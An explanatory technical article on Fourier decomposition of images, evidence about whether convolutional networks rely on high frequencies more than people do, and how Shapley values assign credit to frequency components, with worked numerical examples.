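# Shapley values for the frequency components of an image, and what they show about the high-frequency bias of convolutional networks

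## What are high frequencies in an image, and why do they matter to a classifier?

Any digital image is a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes. The broadest stripes cross the picture once, and the narrowest alternate from one pixel to the next. The broad waves are the image's low frequencies and carry its large shapes and gradual shading. The narrow waves are its high frequencies and carry edges, texture and grain. Researchers use this description to find out which waves an image classifier depends on. According to one popular hypothesis, the high-frequency bias, convolutional networks, long the standard kind of image classifier, rely on the narrow waves more than people do, which makes the networks easy to fool. Chen, Ren and Yan (2022), in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined this hypothesis by giving every wave in an image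 a Shapley value, a share of credit or blame set by a rule from cooperative game theory.

### Splitting an image into waves

Take a grey image $X$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, where $X(m,n)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$. (A colour image has three such grids, and each gets the same treatment.) The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform turns this grid into another of the same size:

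$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{d_1-1}\sum_{n=0}^{d_2-1}X(m,n)\,e^{-i2\pi\left(\frac{um}{d_1}+\frac{vn}{d_2}\right)}$$

Each entry $F(u,v)$, called a coefficient, measures how strongly the image matches a wave that completes $u$ cycles down the picture and $v$ cycles across it. The inverse transform adds the waves up again and returns the original image exactly:

$$X(m,n)=\frac{1}{d_1d_2}\sum_{u=0}^{d_1-1}\sum_{v=0}^{d_2-1}F(u,v)\,e^{i2\pi\left(\frac{um}{d_1}+\frac{vn}{d_2}\right)}$$

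The coefficients are complex numbers, so each has a size (its magnitude) and an angle (its phase). According to Brayer's *Introduction to Fourier Transforms for Image Processing*, the magnitude gives the amount of a wave in the image and the phase gives its position. Phase strongly affects whether an image is recognisable. *Image Processing II* (Nayar, 2022) reproduces a demonstration in which a portrait of Marilyn Monroe stays recognisable when it keeps its phases but takes its magnitudes from the average of many other pictures, and becomes unrecognisable when it keeps its magnitudes but has all its phases set to zero.

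The coefficient $F(0,0)$ belongs to a wave with no cycles, which is a flat grey. It equals the sum of all the pixel values, so dividing it by $d_1d_2$ gives the mean brightness of the image. Some texts, such as MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), put the factor $1/(d_1d_2)$ in the forward transform instead, so $F(0,0)$ is itself the mean.

The transform can be worked out by hand for a row of four pixels with brightnesses 12, 0, 0, 0. Only the first pixel contributes to the sums, and its exponential factor is always 1, so all four coefficients equal 12. The inverse transform then divides by four. The coefficient at $u=0$ gives a constant 3. Those at $u=1$ and $u=3$ combine into one wave, $6\cos(\pi n/2)$, because three cycles over four pixels look the same as one cycle running the other way. In any real-valued image, most waves occupy two mirrored coefficients in this way. The coefficient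 at $u=2$ gives the finest wave that four pixels can represent.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ($u=0$) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coarse wave ($u=1$ and $3$) | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Finest wave ($u=2$) | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Sum of all | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum without the finest wave | 9 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

Removing the finest wave blurs the row, making the bright spot dimmer and spreading it into its neighbours. (Pixel 4 counts as a neighbour of pixel 1 because the transform treats the row as if it repeated forever.) It also makes pixel 3 darker than black. Sharp cuts in the spectrum tend to leave such ripples, known as ringing, so a filtered picture can contain patterns that no photograph would. If the bright pixel sat one place to the right, all four magnitudes would still be 12 and only the phases would change.

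### Rings, bands and filters

Software usually displays the grid of coefficients with the zero frequency moved to the centre. With $u$ and $v$ counted from the centre, the distance $r=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ measures how fine a wave is, and the direction gives the orientation of its stripes. A frequency band is usually a ring around the centre, which contains waves of similar fineness at every orientation.

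A low-pass filter sets every coefficient outside a circle to zero and applies the inverse transform, which leaves a blurred picture. A high-pass filter sets the coefficients inside the circle to zero instead, which leaves edges and fine texture. Adding the two filtered pictures restores the original. Brayer's high-pass example looks entirely black until he stretches its few dark greys over the whole brightness range.

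No natural boundary separates low frequencies from high ones, so two papers can disagree about "high frequencies" simply because they cut in different places. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut at radius 4, 8, 12 or 16 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses three bands, with "low" ending at 25% of the maximum frequency and "high" starting at 80%. Chen and colleagues start "high" at 70% of the maximum in one analysis and at 60% in another. *Beyond Compression* (2026) avoids a single cut by leaving out the zero frequency and dividing the rest of the spectrum into twelve rings that widen outward. The shape of the cut also varies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier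 Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, filter with squares.

### Why photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies

The power of a wave is the square of its magnitude, and the energy of an image is the sum of the powers of its waves. In photographs, power falls with frequency $r$ roughly as $1/r^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ around 2, according to *NFIG* (2025), so doubling the frequency cuts the power of a typical wave to about a quarter.

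There are more fine waves than coarse ones, but this only partly offsets the fall. If a 32-by-32 image followed the $1/r^2$ law exactly, then, excluding its mean, the 48 of 1,023 coefficients within radius 4 of the centre would hold a little over half of the energy. The 57% of coefficients beyond radius 12 would hold about 12%.

Intuitively, power falls with frequency because most of a photograph consists of surfaces on which neighbouring pixels look alike. Edges need high frequencies, but they fill little of the picture. Why the fall should follow a power law is less obvious. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) repeats an explanation from the 1990s that a scene is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) concludes that occlusion, in which objects hide one another, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a power-law spectrum. It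 points to mammograms, where X-rays pass through overlapping tissue and the spectrum still follows a power law, typically a steeper one. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Ruderman reduced a set of grey photographs to pure black and white, and the small correction term in the exponent moved only from 0.19 to 0.20.

This matters for classifiers because many disturbances have a different spectrum from natural images. White noise, which changes every pixel independently, has the same power at all frequencies, so it has little effect on the strong coarse waves but overwhelms the weak fine ones. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) measured this contrast for several kinds of noise and attack in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*. Fine waves can still carry useful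 information despite their low energy. For example, a faint texture may be enough to identify an animal if the classifier can detect it.

### Convolutional networks and attacks on them

A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels wide, across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum at every position, a simple nonlinear function alters the results, and the next layer slides its own filters over them. Sliding a filter is a convolution, which multiplies each Fourier coefficient by its own fixed number, as Nayar derives. So a single filter can strengthen, weaken or shift the waves already present but cannot create new ones. The nonlinear steps between layers mix these waves. The last layer produces a score for each class, and a final formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Standard training uses ordinary labelled images to adjust the filter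 weights until the correct class tends to get a high probability.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network errs. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the network's loss $\ell$ (its error score on the true label $y$) as large as possible within a bound:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(X+\delta),\,y\big)$$

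The subscript $\infty$ means that the bound applies to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10 the usual bound is $\epsilon=8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so no value can change by more than 8 levels, about 3% of the range. People rarely notice the difference.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It computes which small change to each pixel raises the loss fastest, takes a step that way, moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge, and repeats. Chen and colleagues use 20 steps of 2/255 each. A defence can defeat one such attack by accident, for instance by making the gradients useless, and look safer than it is. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack to address this problem. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, two of them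 versions of PGD and two based on other principles. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause errors and made afresh as the network's weights change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) framed this as a contest in which an inner step finds the worst permitted change to each training image and an outer step adjusts the network to classify the changed image correctly. More attack steps require more computation, and the training may not protect against kinds of attack it didn't include, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Accuracy on ordinary images usually drops as well.

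### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The high-frequency bias is the claim that convolutional networks "rely on" high frequencies more than people do. "Rely on" can mean three different things about a network, namely that it *can use* high frequencies, that it *needs* them for its ordinary accuracy, or that it is *vulnerable* to changes in them. Authors often conflate these claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

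It is well established that networks can use high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on high-pass versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and got above 50% accuracy from detail nearly invisible to a person. When they repeated the experiment with only the lowest frequencies, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy still exceeded 30%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports a similar result for networks that guess which collection an image came from, with 79.2% accuracy from high frequencies alone and 70.4% from low ones. Networks evidently use whatever predicts the label, including both high and low frequencies.

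It is harder to show that a classifier needs high frequencies. Wang and colleagues trained networks on filtered CIFAR-10 images and tested them on ordinary ones. Training on the waves within radius 4 gave 62% accuracy, and widening the circle to 16 raised this to 77%. Training on the waves outside the circle gave 20% at radius 4 and roughly 10%, the rate of blind guessing, at the larger radii, although those networks had fitted their training images almost perfectly. Some of this failure must come from the mismatch between filtered training images and ordinary test images. Yin and colleagues, who reported 50% on ImageNet, filtered the test images too. The gain from 62% to 77% suggests that the finer waves add some useful information. Luo and colleagues claim that low frequencies alone cannot give high accuracy, which is plausible, but how much accuracy a network loses depends heavily on which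 frequencies are removed.

The most direct test of vulnerability adds a single wave of fixed strength to an image and records how often the network then errs. Yin and colleagues did this wave by wave on CIFAR-10. The network with standard training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made it far more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest. A network can be sensitive to a frequency without using it to classify ordinary images. For example, a filter may respond strongly to a fine pattern that ordinary photographs hardly contain. The pattern then contributes nothing to normal accuracy but still causes errors when an attacker adds it.

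Papers use the term "frequency bias" for two opposite tendencies. In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) use it to mean that networks exploit high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025), on detectors of forged images, uses it to mean excessive dependence on high frequencies. Lin, Gao and Sang also found that networks learn low frequencies first and move to high ones within about 20 passes through the data, a pattern that *Deep Edge Filter* (2025) calls the "Frequency Principle".

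The two usages are compatible. Lin and colleagues took a network with ordinary training and showed it CIFAR-10 test images containing only the waves beyond a given radius. It classified 43% correctly beyond radius 10, 27% beyond 12, and no more than chance beyond 16. One can read those figures as showing that the network relies more on coarse waves, or that it classifies surprisingly well without them. Only an experiment that gives people and networks the same test can show whether the network relies on fine waves more than a person does.

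## Do convolutional networks rely on high frequencies more than people do?

Researchers have suspected since at least 2017 that convolutional networks depend on parts of the spectrum that people can do without. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) removed some Fourier coefficients from pictures, using filters that in their view left the objects recognisable to people. Networks trained on ordinary pictures did worse on the filtered ones, by 7–8% on photographs of house numbers and by over 18% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on filtered pictures came within 1–2% of the best accuracy on ordinary ones. So the filtered pictures still held nearly everything needed to tell the classes apart, but the networks trained on ordinary pictures had not learned to rely on that information alone.

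### Eight pictures and an assumption about people

Wang and colleagues presented the best-known version of this idea. They split CIFAR-10 test images into low- and high-frequency parts at radius 12. They then picked out eight images for which a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible.

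They used such cases to propose an explanation for why accurate networks are easy to fool. Suppose people see only the low-frequency part $x_l$ of an image $x$, so that $x$ and $x_l$ have the same correct label, but the network gives them different labels. If the network is right about $x$, it is wrong about $x_l$, and an attacker who may change the image by more than the distance between them can fool it by submitting $x_l$. The network therefore cannot be both right about $x$ and robust to changes of that size. On this account, using high frequencies makes networks more accurate but less robust.

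The logic holds, but only if the attacker may change pixels by a large amount. Near a sharp edge, an image and its blurred copy can differ by far more than the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. The assumption about people is a bigger weakness, because Wang and colleagues did not test it on anyone. The eight pictures are also exceptions. When Lin and colleagues split CIFAR-10 test images at the same radius, a ResNet-18 classified 83% correctly from the low-frequency part alone and 24% from the high-frequency part alone.

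Wang and colleagues found a similar oddity in object detection. Removing the waves beyond radius 128 lowered a detector's average precision from 35.6% to 27.5%, but in 1,684 images the detector scored better on some objects without those waves, for no reason a person could see. Such examples suggest that networks and people process images differently but don't measure the difference.

### Noise in one band at a time

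Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested both people and networks with critical band masking, a method from research on hearing. The method adds noise in one frequency band and measures how much is needed to make recognition fail. The less noise this takes, the more the person or network relies on that band.

The experiment used 1,100 ImageNet photographs, each 224 pixels square, from 16 broad categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The photographs were turned grey and their contrast was cut to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. Each noisy picture had noise added in one of seven frequency bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Each band was an octave wide, meaning its top frequency was twice its bottom one. Four noise strengths in each band,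 plus a condition without noise, made 29 conditions. Fourteen people, recruited online, chose one of the 16 categories for each picture, with no time limit. The 76 networks classified the same pictures. Most were convolutional, but some were transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other.

For each observer and band, the researchers found the noise strength that brought accuracy down to 50%, and turned this threshold into a sensitivity level. Level 0 means that even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%. Level 1 means that it took the strongest noise to reach the mark, and each further level, up to 4, means that half as much noise was enough. They numbered the bands $x=0$ to $6$ and fitted a bell curve to the levels:

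$$f(x)=A\,e^{-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}}$$

This curve is the observer's "channel". Its centre is at $1.75\times 2^{\mu}$ cycles per image, and its width at half height is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves. For the average of the 14 people, $\mu=4.50$ and $\sigma=0.42$, so the centre is at 39.6 cycles per image and the channel is 1.00 octave wide, from 28 to 56 cycles. Earlier experiments found similarly narrow channels for reading letters and detecting stripes.

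The networks' channels were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide. The table shows the fitted curve's height at five of the bands for people and three of the networks, calculated from the published values of $A$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

| Observer | 7 cycles | 14 cycles | 28 cycles | 56 cycles | 112 cycles | Width (octaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
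| EfficientNet-L2 (convolutional) | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

ResNet-50's channel has almost the same centre as the human one, 39.3 cycles per image, but spreads about two octaves in either direction. In the experiment, noise both finer and coarser than the human channel disturbed the network. A simple preference for high frequencies would instead have moved the channel towards higher frequencies.

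The width estimates are imprecise. The human curve clearly differs from zero at only two of the seven bands, so the experiment could hardly have detected a narrower channel. Fitting each person separately and averaging the results gives a human width of 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves, which makes the narrowest network's channel 1.6 times as wide as the human one rather than 2.3 times. The narrowest network is ViT-B according to the main text, but the fitted values in the supplement suggest it is EfficientNet-L2. The network with the widest channel, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, is on the supplement's list of networks too inaccurate on pale grey pictures for the method to measure, so the upper end of the range is doubtful.

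A more basic worry is that the scale stops at level 0. An observer that is more sensitive to noise of every kind will be above level 0 in more bands, so its curve will be wider even if its profile has the same shape. ResNet-50 is more sensitive than people in every band of the table, which may account for part of its curve's width. Overall sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, though, because ViT-B is only slightly more sensitive than people at 28 and 56 cycles but much more sensitive at 14 and 112 cycles.

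Subramanian and colleagues also compared versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. Stronger training made the networks harder to attack but widened their channels, making them less like people's. This seems to contradict the single-wave test of Yin and colleagues, in which adversarial training reduced sensitivity to high frequencies. The conflict may come partly from the use of a fixed 50% accuracy threshold. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less accurate even without noise, so a little noise in any band can push them below it. Subramanian and colleagues got very similar curves when they set the threshold relative to each network's noise-free accuracy, but they tried this on only a fraction of the networks.

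The link between wide channels and robustness is also less certain than the main result. Among the adversarially trained networks, it appeared when the attack could change each pixel by up to 10% of the range, but not at the more usual limit of 4/255. The researchers suspect that the smaller attack was too weak to reveal differences between the networks.

### High frequencies against low ones

Lin and colleagues accept that networks can use fine waves that people cannot see, but hold that networks mostly neglect them. One of their ResNet-50s classified 32% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly from the waves within radius 8, and 82% from the waves within radius 12. It classified 41% correctly from the waves beyond radius 8, and 16% from those beyond radius 12. Accuracy was much higher in both cases when the waves between radius 8 and 12 were included, so this network's most useful information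 lay between the coarse and fine ends. The figures vary with training, which is why the 27% given earlier for another of their networks is different.

They trace the network's low use of high frequencies to the training data, in which lower frequencies predict the label better. To test this, they combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of an image from another class, and gave each combined picture the second image's label. They chose the cutoff so that a person would see only the first image. The network trained on the combined pictures classified 64% of test images correctly from the frequencies beyond radius 12, compared with 16% for the ordinary network, but only 10% from those within radius 12.

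None of this conflicts with the masking experiment, because Lin and colleagues compare different bands within the same network, while Subramanian and colleagues compare a network with a person in the same band. In the table above, ResNet-50 is less sensitive to noise at 112 cycles than at 28 or 56, but still far more sensitive there than people are.

### Taking the fine waves away

Masking frequencies with noise shows which ones people use when all are present, but not which ones they need. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels across, so it has no frequencies above 16 cycles per image in either direction. It therefore lacks the whole human channel of 28 to 56 cycles, yet people recognise such pictures. Subramanian and colleagues note that removing frequencies and masking them with noise give different results in people. Comparing people with networks therefore requires both kinds of experiment.

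The simplest way to remove fine waves from a picture is to blur it. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with that of 20 people, measured earlier, on increasingly blurred pictures of objects and faces. With standard training, the network's accuracy dropped sharply, while people's declined gradually. In this sense, the network relies on fine waves more than people do.

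*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether blurring a network's input makes its mistakes more like people's, as it should if high frequencies cause the mistakes that people don't make. The benchmark had just under 12,000 pictures in the same 16 categories, including noisy pictures, silhouettes, sketches and pictures with altered colours. People had seen each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise to stop further processing. The networks received the pictures either as they were or blurred, with no further training.

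The main measure is error consistency. It compares how often a person and a network are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often their accuracies would produce such agreement by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers who are each right 72% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of pictures ($0.72^2+0.28^2$). A $\kappa$ of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. The table also gives the networks' shape bias, the tendency to classify a picture by shape when shape and texture conflict.

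| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Same network, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| Same network, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |

OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 is a large transformer trained on pictures with captions. Blur made its mistakes much more like people's but lowered its accuracy by 6 points, so high frequencies had been helping it in a way they did not help people. Most of the other networks, including convolutional ones, also became more consistent with people under moderate blur. When Wolff and colleagues optimised the filter without constraining its shape, the result was again a low-pass filter, with an error consistency of 0.38. That figure is probably too high, because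 they fitted and tested the filter on the same pictures.

Some of the gain might come from lowering the network's accuracy to the human level, since two observers with the same accuracy can agree more closely than two with different accuracies. But matching human accuracy is not enough, because Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, also has nearly human accuracy and its error consistency is only 0.31. Imagen itself shrinks its input to 64 pixels. Earlier researchers had credited its human-like behaviour to its being a generator, but the transformer's results suggest that the shrinking explains much of it.

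Wolff and colleagues suggest that people may ignore the finest waves because they barely receive them, whatever their brains would do with the information. The optics of the eye blur the image, and the first stages of visual processing weaken fine stripes further, especially in a short glimpse. The best blur for the network roughly matches human sensitivity to stripes at 200 milliseconds, and filtering the pictures by that measured sensitivity worked almost as well as the best blur (0.365). This explanation applies only to brief viewing, since people can see finer detail with more time, and the study did not test longer viewing.

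Viewing time may also explain why the results of the blur study and the masking experiment conflict on whether waves between 28 and 56 cycles matter much to people. The most successful blur is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. On a 224-pixel picture, it halves the strength of waves at about 17 cycles, and leaves about 15% of their strength at 28 cycles and almost none at 56. So it removes most of the channel that people used in the masking experiment of Subramanian and colleagues, where they could look for as long as they liked. In both studies, people make little use of waves finer than 56 cycles, while networks respond to them.

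### Texture and shape

A related claim is that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, whereas people recognise them by shape. This overlaps with the high-frequency bias because much texture is fine-grained. The claims differ because a sharp outline also needs high frequencies, and some textures, such as a zebra's stripes, can be quite coarse.

The evidence for a texture bias comes mainly from the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. They made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is, among answers that match either the shape or the texture, the share that match the shape. According to Lu and colleagues, people score about 0.96 and networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4. Among the networks Subramanian and colleagues tested, those with narrower frequency channels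 had a higher shape bias. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variation, so frequency and shape bias are connected, but most of the variation has other causes.

The cue-conflict test has drawn heavy criticism. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" often includes recognisable parts of objects and also covers the background, so a network has more texture than shape to use. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that people often cannot agree on what the texture is. In its user study, agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With new, clearer pictures, agreement rose to 0.80 for texture and 0.98 for shape. People who pick the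 shape in a cue-conflict picture may therefore do so because they cannot identify the texture.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a simpler test, in which they weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much of their original accuracy 20 people and 12 networks kept. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. At a nearly identical setting, this filter left about half of the high-frequency energy. To disrupt local shape, they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces.

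With texture weakened, people kept 97.9% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 with standard training kept 79.5%. With local shape disrupted, people kept 76.3% and the ResNet-50 only 27.6%. The paper's title is fair as a comparison of cues inside the network, which depends on local shape far more than on texture. But the comparison with people supports part of the older claim, because weakening texture reduced the network's accuracy by about a fifth and barely affected people's. The exact figures may depend on the choice of photographs, most of which the researchers picked because a ResNet-50 classified them with great confidence.

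Training also changes these results a good deal. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 86.7% without texture and 61.8% without local shape. A transformer trained on captioned pictures came close to people on both, with 94.9% and 75.8%. Judging networks by a standard ResNet-50 from the 2010s therefore understates how closely many newer ones resemble people.

### Can training remove the difference?

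Newborn babies see a blurred, pale and low-contrast world. Lu and colleagues trained networks on pictures that changed during training to mimic the development of human vision from birth to age 25. Three versions of the method raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.34 to 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. The mildest version also raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the middle one lowered it by 4.3 points. Under blur, the middle version's performance declined roughly as people's does. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that similar training, based on colour, sharpness and smooth motion, made networks that learned from video more robust to corrupted images.

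Blur alone raised shape bias only to 0.41, while the simulated growth of contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73. The contrast step sets a wave's Fourier coefficient to zero if the wave's power falls below a threshold, which drops as the simulated child grows up. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so this removes mostly fine waves, but it also removes weak coarse ones and keeps strong fine ones. A wave's strength seems to matter at least as much as its fineness for human-like shape bias.

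Brain recordings provide similar evidence. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to classify images while imitating human brain activity in one of seven visual areas. To see which frequencies each network was sensitive to, they attacked it and measured how the attack's power was spread over the spectrum. For all seven networks, a smaller share of the power fell in the octave from 56 to 112 cycles than for an ordinary network. For the networks that imitated higher visual areas, a larger share fell in the human channel and in the very coarsest waves. Imitating brain activity thus shifted the networks away from the finest waves, even though the training gave no instruction about frequency.

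Shao and colleagues also tried the reverse, pushing other networks towards the human channel, the coarsest waves or both by scrambling everything else in some of the training pictures. The networks' sensitivity shifted as intended, but the patterns inside them became hardly any more like those in the brain, so a network can be sensitive to these frequencies and still extract different information from them.

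Convolutional networks with standard training depend on the finest waves more than people do. Noise above about 56 cycles per image disturbs the networks and barely affects people, and people also cope better when blur removes fine detail. But "high-frequency bias" is a misleading name for this difference, because noise coarser than the human channel also disturbs the same networks too easily. Transformers have wide channels too, so the difference is not specific to convolution, and it shrinks with better training. These experiments don't show which waves help or hurt in a particular picture. Shapley values can show that for a network, but none of these studies includes a comparable measurement in people.

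## How does a Shapley value divide a prediction among frequency components?

The effect of removing a wave from an image depends on which other waves are still there. Fine detail may sharpen an outline when coarser waves supply one, and look like noise when they don't. A single filtering experiment therefore cannot settle how much a wave contributes. The same problem arises in cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might divide it, because a worker's usefulness depends on who else is working. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed adding people to the group one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in the total, and averaging each person's credits over every possible order. Chen and colleagues apply this rule with waves in place of people and a network's output in place of earnings.

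### From an image to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function, which gives a number to every group of players, or coalition. For an image $X$ with true class $y$, the players are all the Fourier coefficients except the one that holds the mean:

$$N=\{F(u,v):(u,v)\neq(0,0)\}$$

A 32-by-32 image has 1,023 players. Waves with the same $u$ and $v$ in two different photographs are different players and may have very different Shapley values.

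A coalition $S$ is a set of waves that are present together. To build the matching picture, Chen and colleagues make a mask $\sigma_S$ the size of the spectrum. It holds a 1 for the mean and for every coefficient in the coalition, and a 0 everywhere else. They multiply the spectrum by the mask entry by entry ($\odot$), apply the inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, and feed the filtered picture to the network:

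$$f(S)=f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\sigma_S\odot F)\big)_y$$

The subscript $y$ denotes the network's output for the true class. That class stays the same for every coalition, even when the network would classify the filtered image differently. Researchers who attribute predictions to pixels instead of frequency components use a game of the same form, which *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) describes. They keep some pixels, replace the others with a fixed baseline, and record the score for one class. In the frequency game of Chen and colleagues, the baseline is zero.

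"Output" could mean the raw score for a class or the probability that the network's final formula, usually called softmax, computes from the scores. The paper doesn't specify which, but it probably means the probability, because the script that calculates the Shapley values in Chen and colleagues' released code is named "Shapley_softmax".

The value of a coalition is what its waves add to the output for a flat picture that contains only the mean:

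$$V(S)=f(S)-f(\varnothing)$$

Suppose a network gives the class "frog" a probability of 0.15 for a plain green square and 0.95 for a photograph of a frog with the same average green. The Shapley values of the waves then add up to the difference, 0.80. The average green may also have helped the network, but it gets no share of the 0.80 because the plain square already contains it.

The definition treats the two mirrored coefficients of a wave as separate players. When a coalition contains only one of them, the inverse transform returns complex numbers instead of brightnesses, and keeping only the real part leaves that wave at half its strength in the picture. De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues avoid this problem in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (2020) by making each mirrored pair a single player.

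### Averaging over every order

Imagine starting with the flat picture and adding the waves one by one until the photograph is complete. Each wave changes the output when it joins, and the size of that change is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value of wave $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ players:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[V(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-V(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

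Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of waves that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders have the same set of waves before $i$, so one can also add up over coalitions:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w(s)\,\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big],\qquad w(s)=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ without $i$, and $s$ is the number of waves in $S$. These waves have $s!$ possible orders, and the waves that come after $i$ have $(n-1-s)!$. The fraction $w(s)$ is therefore the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the waves in $S$ come before $i$, so the two formulas always agree.

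Luo and colleagues write the same fraction as $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$. Every coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ has the same total weight, $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. So a wave's value depends as much on nearly empty pictures as on nearly complete ones. In about half of the comparisons, more than half of the other waves are missing.

With 1,023 players there are $2^{1023}$ coalitions, far too many to try. In practice, researchers group neighbouring coefficients and sample some of the orders.

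### A game with three bands

With three players, the whole calculation fits on a page. Let L, M and H be the low, middle and high frequencies of one image, and suppose that a network responds to the filtered pictures as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Bands present | Probability of the true class | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean only) | 0.10 | 0 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| M | 0.30 | 0.20 |
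| H | 0.10 | 0 |
| L and M | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| L and H | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| M and H | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| L, M and H | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Three bands can join in six orders. In the order L, H, M, for instance, L raises the value from 0 to 0.40, H lowers it to 0.30, and M raises it to 0.85.

| Order | L adds | M adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, H | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| L, H, M | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
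| M, L, H | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| M, H, L | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| H, L, M | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |
| H, M, L | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.017 |

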